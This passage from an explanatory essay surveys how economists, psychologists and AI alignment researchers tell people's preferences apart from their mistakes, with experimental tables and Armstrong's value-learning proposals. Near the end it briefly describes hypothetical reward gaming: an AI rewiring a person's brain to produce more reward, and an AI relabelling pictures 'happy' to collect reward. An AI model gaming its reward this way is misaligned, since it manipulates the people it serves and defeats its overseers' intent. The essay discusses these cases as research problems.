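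One example is an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. The experimenters gave some students a coffee mug and asked how much money they would accept to give it up. They asked other students how much money they would want instead of a mug. Both groups faced the same choice between leaving with a mug and leaving with money, but the median value was $7.12 for the first group and $3.12 for the second. The wording doesn't seem like a good reason for such a large difference. Even if we call the difference irrational, we still don't know whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

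They make the same point with an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. People who chose late in the afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, whatever time of day the snack would arrive. The time of choosing seems irrelevant to what someone should eat a week later, but we still can't tell from this whether an apple or a Mars bar would be the rational choice. Without the influence of hunger, a person might not have any preference at all.

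Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. When energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, customers who choose a more expensive offer are making a mistake, because everyone agrees that paying less is better. The gambler's fallacy is also a clear mistake, because the chance that a fair coin lands tails doesn't depend on who is betting. Kőszegi and Rabin's method works best in such cases, and it assumes that the woman's liking for oranges stays the same while her beliefs change. If she also liked apples more in the morning and oranges more at night, we could not tell from the coin bets which preference was the true one.

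Some defenders of the approach think it doesn't need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that we can interpret the approach in terms of structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. This answers the complaint about psychology, but a person could have perfectly coherent preferences whichever of the two amounts they valued the mug at.

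Sugden later proposed an alternative in his book *The Community of Advantage*, which is to judge policies by the opportunities they give people. In *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021), Bernheim replied to Sugden's criticisms of the field and argued that the alternative also has limitations. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) also concludes that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives Sugden's criticism. The framework is well placed to survive it because it involves no claims about what a fully rational version of the person would want. Bernheim had already raised a similar objection to the search for true preferences in 2008, arguing that many explanations fit the same choices and that some people may have no coherent goals to find.

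### Asking people whether they made a mistake

Another approach is to show people their inconsistent choices and let them decide what to do. Leonard Savage once found that his own choices between gambles broke one of the axioms behind his representation theorem. He reversed one of the choices and wrote that he had "corrected an error."

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would do the same. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw a series of rules for choosing between lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that the decision could affect their pay. Six of the rules were standard axioms, such as transitivity. Another six were deliberately unappealing opposites, such as a rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to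 A. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposites to find out how many people would accept any rule an experimenter showed them.

The subjects then made 33 lottery choices, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had designed to tempt them into breaking the axioms. Finally, the subjects saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

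On average, about 85% of subjects accepted each axiom and about 10% accepted its opposite. Accepting an axiom did not make people more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, and the difference was not statistically significant. The table shows what people did when their choices conflicted with an axiom they had accepted, leaving out a few cases in which they made other changes.

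| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice when the same question comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Keep the same choice when an option you rejected disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Keep the same choice when a part that both lotteries share changes | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
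| Keep the same choice when both lotteries are mixed with a third | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Never take a lottery that is worse at every level of prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

When a conflict involved one of the opposite rules, people changed their choices only 20% of the time and dropped the rule 35% of the time. So they weren't simply obeying whatever rule was on the screen. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the axioms are mistakes by people's own standards, though they don't claim this of all violations.

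Subjects were least likely to change their choices to fit the last axiom in the table, which rules out taking a lottery that is worse at every level of prize. This is puzzling, because economists would consider taking one about as clear a mistake as there is, and 90% of subjects accepted the rule against it. They may have found the on-screen explanation hard to follow, since all three axioms with the lowest revision rates involve mixtures of lotteries. Tiredness may also have contributed, because subjects left more conflicts unresolved towards the end, although that difference was not statistically significant in the main experiment.

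A follow-up with 500 people online gave weaker support. It tested only the axiom about mixing both lotteries with a third. People still preferred the axiom to its opposite, by 75% to 25%. But when their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed those choices 31% of the time, whether the rule was the axiom or its opposite. For this axiom and these participants, a revised choice is therefore poor evidence that the first one was a mistake.

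When people revise their choices, an observer still has to assume that the revised choice is a better guide to what they want. Nielsen and Rehbeck state this assumption openly and defend it by arguing that people had more information the second time. That defense is reasonable for lotteries, where the second look shows people something they had missed. It is less clearly reasonable for the woman in labor, who also has more information when she changes her mind but is in great pain.

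## How do people infer each other's goals?

People tell preferences from mistakes every day, though economists find it hard to do. When someone pulls at a door marked "push", we assume that they want to get in and have misread the sign. Psychologists call this capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and mistakes to others *theory of mind*. The leading account of how it works is *inverse planning*, in which an observer works backward from someone's actions to the goals that produced them. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares this to the way the visual system works backward from an image to the scene that produced it.

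### Working backward from a walk

Suppose a woman is walking toward a café, with a bookshop farther along the street. It is lunchtime, so before she reaches the café, let the observer's prior be 70% that she wants the café and 30% that she wants the bookshop. The observer also has a model of how people act on their goals. Let it be that people take the efficient step toward their goal 90% of the time. Bayes' rule combines the two:

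P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The woman then walks past the café door.

| Assumed planner | Her goal | Prior | Chance of passing the café | Prior × chance | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | Café | 70% | 10% | 0.07 | 21% |
| Efficient | Bookshop | 30% | 90% | 0.27 | 79% |
| Reversed | Café | 70% | 90% | 0.63 | 95% |
| Reversed | Bookshop | 30% | 10% | 0.03 | 5% |

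An observer who assumes the efficient planner changes their mind and now thinks she probably wants the bookshop. An observer who assumes the reversed planner, in which people usually step away from what they want, becomes almost certain that she wants the café. If she goes into the bookshop, each observer will grow more confident in their conclusion.

Inverse planning is therefore still subject to the no-free-lunch result. It gives a definite answer because the observer assumes that people move toward their goals. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the problem can't be solved without strong prior knowledge of what other minds are like. The planner in their model is Boltzmann-rational.

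### Judging goals in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum describe a woman walking down the street who stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, have changed her mind, or have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. They built a model for each explanation. In the first, the agent has a single fixed goal and any detour is noise. In the second, the goal can change along the way. In the third, the agent can plan a stop before the final goal. For comparison, they added a simple rule that ignores planning and takes the goal to be whatever the agent last moved toward.

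They tested the models on people who watched animated dots move through mazes. In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 clips, each of which paused partway, and rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each of three marked goals. In some clips the dot went around a wall when it could have taken a shortcut through a gap. The gap lay on the shortest route to goal B. People considered that a dot heading for B would have gone through it, so they rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the dot's latest steps suited both equally well.

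In the second experiment, another 16 people saw longer stretches of the route and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete routes and predicted which way the same dot would go from a new starting place. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgments, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Goal so far | Earlier goal | Next route |
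|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first two experiments, because most of the clips had an obvious answer. It did much worse in the third, where people had to learn something lasting about the dot. No single prior over goals fitted best in every experiment. People seem to expect different kinds of goals in different tasks, and the researchers had to compare models to find out which.

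The third experiment also shows how people avoid reading too much into a route. An observer can explain any path perfectly by adding stops to the supposed goal until it includes every step, much as the greedy pair explains any behavior by rewarding whatever a person does. Baker and colleagues prevent this by giving goals with stops a lower prior probability. A stop is then believable only if it explains a large detour, or if the dot passes through the same place from several starting points. People's judgments followed this pattern closely.

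Simplicity works here because the observer has already fixed the planner and is only choosing among goals. Even so, the observer can mistake a habit for a wish. If someone always drives home the long way because they misremember the map, the observer will conclude that they want to visit something on the route. The same problem arises with the student who starts nearly every paper too late.

### Inferring beliefs along with desires

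The maze models assume that the agent knows the whole maze, so they can't represent someone who acts on a false belief. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) removed that assumption, so its observer has to infer beliefs and desires together, as Davidson's interpreter does.

In their main example, a man leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. There are Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks, but the campus has only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

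People who watch this say that he likes Mexican food best, although there is no Mexican truck in the scene. He would have stopped at the first truck if he liked Korean food best, or stayed at the second if he liked Lebanese food best. His walk makes sense if he wanted Mexican food and thought a Mexican truck might be behind the building. His return shows that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese.

The model makes the same inference by evaluating many combinations of initial beliefs and desires. For each one, it calculates what the man would see from each position, how he would update his beliefs, and which steps would then be worth the effort. It then raises the probability of the combinations that make his actual route likely.

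In the first experiment, 16 people from MIT's volunteer pool rated the walker's beliefs and desires in 73 such scenes. In the second, 176 Americans recruited online saw only the walker's route and had to work out where three hidden food carts were. The researchers also tested simplified models.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker always knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
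| Walking costs no effort | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving out either false beliefs or effort made the model worse at predicting people's judgments about both desires and beliefs. People seem to use their judgments about desires to inform their judgments about beliefs, and vice versa. The rule based on direction of movement predicted belief ratings about as well as the full model, but it did worse on the other two tasks, and the researchers had to refit it for each experiment.

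These correlations measure how well a model predicts observers' judgments, not whether those judgments are right, because the walkers were animated shapes with no real desires. Baker and colleagues also chose the amount of noise in the planner to match the observers' ratings, and they left out five of their original 78 scenes because no rational walker would have behaved as the walkers in those scenes did. The results are therefore good evidence that people assume others are roughly rational, at least when watching someone walk to get lunch, but they can't show whether that assumption is true.

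Baker and colleagues think the assumption that people act rationally is often true in such settings. Moving efficiently toward food is an ancient problem that people may solve well, and they may be equally good at recognizing when others solve it. But people could apply the same assumption where human planning is poor. The researchers suggest that experiments on irrational choice are so striking because our intuitions "over-attribute rationality to ourselves and others."

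### Expectations of efficiency in infancy

Infants seem to expect efficient action before they can talk. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) introduced a test in which infants watch a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a larger circle. The experimenters then remove the obstacle, so the efficient path is straight across. Infants look longer if the circle still jumps than if it goes straight, which researchers usually take as a sign of surprise. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) reports the effect at nine months as well as twelve.

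In *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely argue that infants interpret a movement as aimed at a goal when it is the most efficient way to reach that goal. Infants can also use this principle to learn about their surroundings. If one-year-olds see something jump on its way to a goal while a screen hides the ground beneath it, they infer that there is an obstacle behind the screen. Infants could make these inferences without thinking about minds, by comparing the movement with the layout of the scene rather than with anyone's beliefs.

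Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, asked whether infants can also work out which of two goals someone values more. They assume that an agent weighs the reward R of reaching a goal against the cost C of the action:

utility = R(goal) − C(action)

Infants first saw a round character jump a low barrier to reach a square but refuse to jump a medium one. It jumped the medium barrier to reach a triangle but refused to jump a high one. If the low, medium and high jumps take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, the square must be worth between 1 and 2 units to the character, and the triangle between 2 and 3. The character reached each target equally often, so infants couldn't infer a preference from how often it reached them.

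The infants then saw the character choose between the two targets on flat ground. Across three experiments with 80 infants, they looked for an average of 27.0 seconds when it chose the square and 21.6 seconds when it chose the triangle. The result held when the later experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and gaps, so infants weren't just tracking how high the character went. Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Ground*, found that slightly older infants also expect a character to prefer the goal for which it has risked jumping a deeper trench. Infants also expect teamwork to be efficient. Mascaro and Csibra (2022), in *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*, found that 14-month-olds look longer when two characters cooperate in a way that wastes effort overall, even if each character's own movements are efficient.

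*Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* notes that psychologists still disagree about why infants look longer at some events. The cause could be an expectation about goals or something simpler in the display. But if infants do expect efficient action, people don't arrive at that assumption by comparing it with every alternative. Such a comparison couldn't settle the question anyway, because a character that enjoyed effort, hated both targets, and always did what it liked least would make the same jumps.

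Infants also apply the principle where it doesn't belong, so even if it is universal, useful and present early in life, it isn't always accurate. Csibra and Gergely report that infants attribute goals to boxes, balls and shapes on a screen, as long as the objects' movements vary somewhat. Infants may also expect a person to do something physically impossible if it looks like the most efficient option.

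### Recognizing a failed plan

Treating mistakes as random slips works badly when someone follows a bad plan. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out that even 18-month-olds will help an adult whose plan has failed, so they must be able to recognize a goal the adult never reaches. Their method, *Sequential Inverse Plan Search*, assumes that people plan only a little way ahead.

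The assumed agent works as follows:

1. It draws a random limit on how many future situations it will consider.
2. It searches for a promising plan within that limit. The search is slightly random too, so it can miss the best route.
3. It follows the plan until the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, and then plans again.

The observer keeps many guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. After each of the agent's moves, the observer gives more weight to the guesses that fit the move and less to the others. The observer extends a plan only when the agent reaches its end, which saves a lot of the effort of working out the best behavior for every possible goal in advance.

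In one test, an agent moves through a maze to collect one of three gems, some of which are behind locked doors. Each key works only once. The agent picks up a key, passes the door to the red gem, and uses the key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem. But it needed to collect two other keys first, and now it can't reach the blue gem. The method still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because an agent that planned only a few steps ahead would have made this mistake.

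In another test, the agent sets off without a key it needs and has to go back for it. A Boltzmann-rational model treats the return trip as random error, so it still favors the yellow gem, which the agent seemed to want at first. People change their guess to the blue gem when the agent turns back, and Sequential Inverse Plan Search makes the same switch. In a pilot study with only eight people, participants judged ten routes, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with Sequential Inverse Plan Search and 0.51 with the Boltzmann model.

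Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested whether the inferences were correct, which the food truck experiments did not. They had five people play the games. Three-quarters of the way through, the method ranked the player's true goal first in 79% of cases in the gem game and 73% in a game about spelling words with lettered blocks, compared with 33% and 20% for guessing. The method was less accurate when simulated agents planned differently from how it assumed. In the block game, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the agents used a cruder estimate of how far they were from finishing.

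These tests varied how well the agents planned, but every agent was still trying to reach its goal, and the observer had a short list of goals that included the right one. The method also covers only some kinds of mistake, such as failing to think far enough ahead. The student with the late paper did think ahead, but relied on a forecast that was too optimistic. To recognize that mistake, an observer would need a model of planning that includes optimism.

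### Learning whether someone is generous

People also have to judge motives, such as generosity or envy, that they can't see in a route through a maze. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) studied this in *Inferring Hidden Motives* with a game in which one player chooses between two ways of paying both players. Another participant predicts the choice, sees it, and then predicts the next one.

Different motives can explain the same choice. Suppose a player can either split points equally, 3 each, or take 4 and leave the other person 1, and chooses the equal split. They may care about the other person's points. If they value each of those points at 0.6 of their own, the equal split is worth 4.8 to them and the unequal one 4.6. Or they may care nothing for the other person but feel guilty about being ahead. If guilt subtracts 0.5 for each point they are ahead, the equal split is worth 3 to them and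 the unequal one 2.5.

Another game can separate these explanations. If the player must choose between 3 points for each person and 3 for themselves with 5 for the other, someone who cares about the other person will choose the second option. Someone who only feels guilty about being ahead will have no reason to prefer either. More observation helps here because the observer already assumes that players tend to choose what they value more.

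In the model of Stanley and colleagues, the observer starts with a range of possible strengths for each motive and narrows it after each choice a player makes. The model matched people's predictions better than methods that don't use Bayes' rule, and better than over 15,000 models that sort players into fixed types, such as "selfish" or "fair". People seem to think of others as more or less generous or envious rather than as fixed types.

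Their starting assumptions were partly wrong. They correctly expected players to care mostly about themselves, and most players valued their own points about nine times as much as a stranger's. But they expected players to dislike being behind more than being ahead, and the players' choices suggested the opposite.

This shared expectation clearly doesn't match behavior, and a participant can correct it by watching more choices. It is less certain that the expectation is also wrong about motives. Stanley and colleagues estimated what players wanted by selecting a formula from 526 candidates and assuming that players' departures from it were random noise. If players regularly misjudged what they would enjoy, the researchers would have counted those errors as preferences.

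### Does agreement make the judgments accurate?

People who watch the same walk to a food truck agree about what the walker wants because they start with similar ideas about which goals are likely and how efficiently people pursue them. Observers have some reason to trust these ideas, since they have the same kind of brain as the walker and may plan a walk to lunch in much the same way. But two observers who share an assumption will agree even when it is false, so their agreement adds little evidence that it is true.

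People agree less about the reasons for more complicated behavior. In the 1984 study by Joan Miller that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, American adults more often mentioned the person's character, while Indian adults more often mentioned the circumstances. If observers differed this way about the late paper, one might think the student was careless and another that family duties had left too little time. A friend who accepted the first explanation might offer reminders, while one who accepted the second might offer to take over some of the duties. The missed deadline fits both explanations, so which one observers choose depends on what they already believe about people. Armstrong calls such beliefs normative assumptions when they concern which values are likely or what counts as a mistake, because behavior alone can't supply them.

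Observers may also fail to notice a bias that they share. The psychology students underestimated how long their theses would take, even though they had every reason to know their own habits. If we use our own minds as a guide to other people's, we can make the same kind of error about them. Suppose a friend of the student also believes that two weeks is plenty of time to write a paper. When the student misses the deadline, the forecast will still seem reasonable to the friend, who may conclude instead that the student never cared much about finishing on time.

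## Which extra assumptions could pin down human values?

We have to give a machine normative assumptions if we want it to interpret people the way they interpret each other. Each assumption makes one compatible planner-reward pair more probable than another, although both predict the same policy. We can build an assumption into the observer's prior, for example by treating perverse planners as rare, or add a learning rule, such as "if someone groans after eating cake, doubt that they wanted it."

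Armstrong concludes that a normative assumption is part of what we mean by a person's values, and not just a way of measuring them, because no observation could confirm the assumption.

The main proposals restrict different things:

| What the observer assumes | What this excludes | What it leaves open | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are close to rational, perhaps within limits of time and computation | The person who always does what they hate | The person who values doing exactly what they do | Decision theory and evolution |
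| Human goals are few and familiar | The person who values nothing, or only their own habits | The cake lover and the weak-willed dieter | Our knowledge of people |
| People mostly tell the truth about their wishes and mistakes | The student who secretly wanted to be late | Lies, and errors that people don't notice | The people themselves |
| Certain parts of the mind have certain roles | Accounts that need a different mechanism | Accounts that give the same parts different roles | Psychology and neuroscience |

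### Assuming that people are nearly rational

The assumption that the planner is rational rules out the reversed pair and any planner that ignores the reward function, but it doesn't rule out a reward function that values only the person's habits. In a 2020 talk, Armstrong noted that one of the simplest explanations of human behavior is that every decision anyone has ever made was the best one available. The rationality assumption gives us no reason to reject that explanation.

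One reader of Armstrong's posts suggested a weaker assumption, that a planner is more probable the more reward it would earn on average over many randomly chosen reward functions, since evolution should have favored such planners. Suppose lunch is worth 1 if the person gets the dish they like and −1 if they don't, and they are equally likely to like cake or salad. A sensible planner averages 1, an indifferent planner 0 and a reversed planner −1. If probability rises exponentially with this average, the three planners have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The assumption therefore makes the sensible planner more probable than the reversed one, but it doesn't rule out pairing a sensible planner with a reward function that values only the person's habits.

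Another version, *resource rationality*, assumes that people make good use of limited time and computation. They keep thinking about a decision only while the expected improvement outweighs the effort. If comparing every sandwich in the shop would improve someone's lunch by 1 point but take 2 points of effort, taking the first decent sandwich is not a mistake.

This explains many apparent errors, but it also adds an unknown, the effort that thinking takes. Someone who doesn't compare sandwiches may find comparing them too much effort, or may hardly care about lunch. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a related idea, that many biases were efficient in the environments where our ancestors evolved. They think this idea would be extremely difficult to apply and object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

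### Assuming that human goals are familiar

We can exclude the greedy pair by assuming that people want things like food, money, company and a good reputation, and that nobody wants only to do whatever they already do. Inverse planning models include a strong assumption of this kind when they give the observer a short list of possible goals. But the list reflects the experience of whoever wrote it. Someone who had never heard of religious fasting might classify it as a failure to find food.

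Familiarity also can't settle the cases people argue about. Loving cake and wanting to lose weight are both ordinary human goals, so familiarity rules out neither the cake lover nor the dieter.

Another reader thought Armstrong had given up on simple rules after rejecting only one. The reader proposed collecting examples of what people do and don't do, such as making a sandwich and not stabbing themselves. A computer would then search for a pair that predicts these examples, gives high rewards to what people do and low rewards to what they avoid, and has a simple planner and a simple reward function. The greedy pair does very well on everything except simplicity, so only the simplicity requirement could rule it out. Even if it did, a simple reward function that rewards whatever people usually do would still reward the student for starting late.

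### Trusting what people say

The student will probably say that they wanted to finish on time and regret not starting sooner. If we assume that such testimony is true, we can reject the explanation that the student wanted to be late.

Armstrong considers a person who has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. Speech is a kind of behavior, so without further assumptions they might prefer the iPhone and just enjoy saying those words. If we assume that their regret is sincere, they must prefer the sword. A strange explanation is still possible, in which they want the sword, want to lie about it, and always fail.

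We can address this explanation by watching what the person does before the gift arrives. If they keep trying to get the sword and then say they are pleased with it, the simplest account is that they are good at both getting what they want and talking about it. Simplicity helps here because we have already assumed that people's words are connected to their values.

The assumption needs exceptions. People often claim to like a present when it comes from a beloved but formal relative. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* contrasts a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer with an insecure employee speaking on stage in front of the whole office. We expect the first person to be more honest because we already have a model of people. A long list of exceptions would also remove much of the benefit of the assumption's simplicity.

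Training a machine on people's labels of which statements are lies still relies on their testimony, and *Normative assumptions* points out that the labels can also be wrong or dishonest. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values, and that people have blind spots about their own biases. Testimony is therefore least reliable about mistakes that a person doesn't recognize.

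### Looking inside Alice

In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker and calls Bob's bet, either to win his money or to flatter him by losing. Bob could have any of 990 hands, and only one of them, a pair of tens, would beat hers, but he has been playing very confidently.

Alice might be following either of these algorithms:

- **For money:** Estimate her chance of winning from the cards. Call if it is above 50%, and otherwise fold.
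- **For love:** Estimate her chance of winning from Bob's behavior. Call if it is below 50%, and otherwise fold.

If all of Bob's hands are equally likely, the first algorithm calculates her chance of winning as 989 in 990, so she calls. The second algorithm treats Bob's confidence as evidence that she will probably lose, so she also calls.

In real life, we could instead watch how Alice responds when Bob flirts with her, or what she does if she glimpses his cards. Armstrong agrees that this would usually settle the question, but argues in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that it works only because we assume Alice is like other people. An agent could want Bob but act in every situation exactly as a money-loving Alice would. We dismiss this possibility because no human we know is like that. Armstrong therefore describes learning values as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice."

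Reading Alice's algorithm raises the *symbol-grounding problem* of working out what the parts of a mind or program stand for. Suppose the number in the second algorithm is Bob's chance of winning instead of Alice's. Then Alice calls when she thinks Bob will lose, so she wants his money after all, and we concluded the opposite because we mislabeled the number.

In the 2020 talk, Armstrong showed that the difficulty remains even if we know how an agent's parts are connected. In a simple diagram of an agent, observations affect both its knowledge and its preferences, and these combine to produce an action. If we erase the labels, we can swap "knowledge" and "preferences" without changing the diagram. Knowing the structure therefore rules out a vast number of explanations, but not enough to identify the agent's preferences.

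Armstrong proposes testing what internal states predict. If a pattern of brain activity reliably predicts whether a person is rich, it is a good candidate for that person's idea of being rich. The test requires some care, because a brain has so many possible patterns that a complicated one could match almost anything by chance.

The approach also allows two agents with identical behavior to have different preferences. Dennett would object, since he thinks having a desire just means being predictable in a certain way. Someone who thinks desires depend partly on a mind's internal workings would find this possibility easier to accept.

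### When is a price a mistake?

Armstrong often tests these ideas on anchoring, the influence of what Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, call "random and uninformative starting points". *Three anchorings* compares three reasons why someone might pay more for one box of chocolates than for another:

- They have just thought about a high number instead of a low one.
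- The vendor is polite instead of rude.
- The chocolates are delicious instead of disgusting.

In each case, changing one detail changes the price. But Armstrong expects almost everyone to call the first case a bias and the third a preference, and he expects disagreement about the second.

*Normative assumptions* tries to explain these judgments by the stories people tell about themselves. In these stories, people have a few broad emotions, such as shame and joy, and small, isolated preferences are quirks they could lose without really changing. A random number in a quiet classroom involves no emotion we consider important, so we call its effect a bias. An insult from the vendor does involve such an emotion. If the exchange is broadcast to the world, the buyer's reputation is also at stake, and refusing to pay much seems perfectly rational.

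Armstrong suggests training an AI to recognize the emotions and stories that matter most to people before it tries to interpret their statements. He admits that people would still have to choose the categories and label the examples, and that different cultures would resolve the unclear cases differently.

He has also sketched a way to classify anchoring by looking inside the person's mind. Suppose someone watches a film clip and then says how much they would pay for a chocolate bar. One part of the mind, the modeler, selects the details that seem relevant and sends them to another, the assessor, which sets a price. The clip also influences the assessor directly. The person offers £3 instead of £1 if a wheel in the clip lands on £100 instead of £0.01, and does the same if the clip shows that the bar contains nuts.

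In a human-like mind, the modeler passes on the information about nuts but not the number on the wheel. Armstrong assumes that anything the modeler leaves out is irrelevant to what the person values, so the wheel's effect on the price counts as a bias and the effect of the nuts counts as a preference. Another agent's modeler might pass on the number and leave out the nuts. That agent would pay the same prices, but we would classify its liking for nuts as the bias.

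Real cases may be harder to classify. Sher, McKenzie and colleagues argue that some apparent biases are reasonable responses to subtle information in how a choice is presented. For example, a high asking price may be evidence of quality, while the number on a wheel isn't. If a buyer takes the asking price into account without noticing, Armstrong's rule would wrongly classify its effect as a bias, like the effect of the wheel.

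A reader of *Normative assumptions* also pointed out that someone could enjoy anchoring and pay extra for the experience, as other people pay for a film. We reject this explanation because anchoring isn't the sort of thing people care about, and the reader concluded that we need psychology to learn what people do care about.

### Do feelings show what people value?

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) had already proposed an answer based on *affect*, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a thought or experience. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much future reward a situation will lead to. Sotala suggests that the brain stores part of its value function as affect. On this view, our values are concepts that feel good or bad because of the rewards we have associated with them.

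This fits some facts about how feelings spread. A person who is attacked on a street may come to fear the street, and then anything that might lead them there. A reinforcement learning program similarly updates its estimates by passing the value of one situation back to the situations that come before it.

Emotional reactions can also show that a choice was a mistake. In one psychological test, children point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will receive the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the five treats and get two. If we treated their choices as preferences, we would conclude that they want fewer treats. Sotala presumes that the children were unhappy, although the researchers didn't report how they reacted.

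But feelings can conflict. The brain processes "wanting" and "liking" differently, so a person can crave something without enjoying it. Sotala gives priority to liking because it seems closer to what we care about, and calls this a preliminary conjecture. This is a normative assumption that people could reasonably dispute. For example, a parent may want to get up for a crying baby without liking it at all.

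Sotala imagines an AI that first identifies what a person finds rewarding, then maps how they feel about different concepts, and uses the map to rank possible outcomes. To stop the AI from rewiring the person's brain to produce more reward, Sotala would have it check its actions against the person's present values. Sotala says the theory isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions. It also doesn't fully explain why people act against desires they endorse, as many addicts do.

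### Building values from partial preferences

Armstrong combined several of these assumptions in a research agenda. The Future of Life Institute (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the assumptions and definitions and the AI does most of the inference about preferences.

The agenda starts from *partial preferences*, which are comparisons a person makes in their own mental model of a situation, changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. One example is "I wish I were rich rather than poor." Armstrong chooses to count such comparisons as preferences, and says that nothing forces us to.

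An AI would build a complete set of values roughly as follows:

1. It finds the person's partial preferences and how strong they are, using short hypothetical questions. Longer conversations might create preferences that weren't there before.
2. It works out what the person's concepts refer to in the world.
3. It groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations, and adds them up according to their strength.
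4. It adjusts their weights using *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what to prefer.

Suppose the dieter's desire for cake has a weight of 3 and the desire to be healthy has a weight of 2. Adding these up would favor cake. But if the dieter also wishes to be less governed by cravings, and this wish halves the weight of the desire for cake to 1.5, the desire to be healthy outweighs it.

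The method would also correct some false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they think it will make them happy and respected, the AI would treat happiness and respect as the real preferences. But the method wouldn't make anyone kinder, so the preferences it inferred for a selfish person would also be selfish. Armstrong also expects many people to reject a machine's account of what they really want, partly because it comes from a machine.

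Armstrong thought there was at least a 10% chance that this route would lead to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of the ideas would be very useful elsewhere. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* is sympathetic but compares the plan to early image recognition, where researchers designed many features by hand and later got better results from large models with few such features. It also warns that people often make statements about how to reason that would be disastrous for an AI to follow. This is a serious problem for step 4, which gives such statements power over everything else.

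*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a more basic objection to representing values as a utility function. Some values may be *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures them. The dieter may be able to trade cake against health, but there may be no number for how much friendship would justify betraying a principle. Armstrong wants a utility function mainly because it seems more likely to stay stable as an AI changes itself, but that doesn't show that human values fit into one.

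### Extending values to new situations

Even if we correctly described what people want today, we might not know what they would want in a very different world. Sotala gives the example of American law, under which landowners traditionally also owned the air above their land, without limit. After the airplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. To predict whether landowners would accept the change, we would need to know why they cared about owning the air, not just what they wanted before airplanes.

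Armstrong later focused on this problem, which he called *concept extrapolation*. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he describes an AI that gets a reward for pictures labeled "happy". In its training data, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has the word "sad". The AI then learns to change the words, and can produce an unsmiling face labeled "happy". It now has to decide whether the reward was for the smile or the word.

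In Armstrong's approach, the AI notices that the two features can vary separately and generates a possible reward function for each. New unlabeled pictures can reveal which features vary separately, but they don't indicate which one we care about, so someone still has to choose.

Armstrong hopes this choice will often be easy. An AI trained on videos of happy people might conclude that its goal is to make more such videos. But real human happiness also fits the training data much better than stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons do, so it should be near the top of the list. He calls this a strong belief that he hasn't proved. The approach also starts from human judgments, because it depends on whoever chose the videos having recognized happiness correctly.

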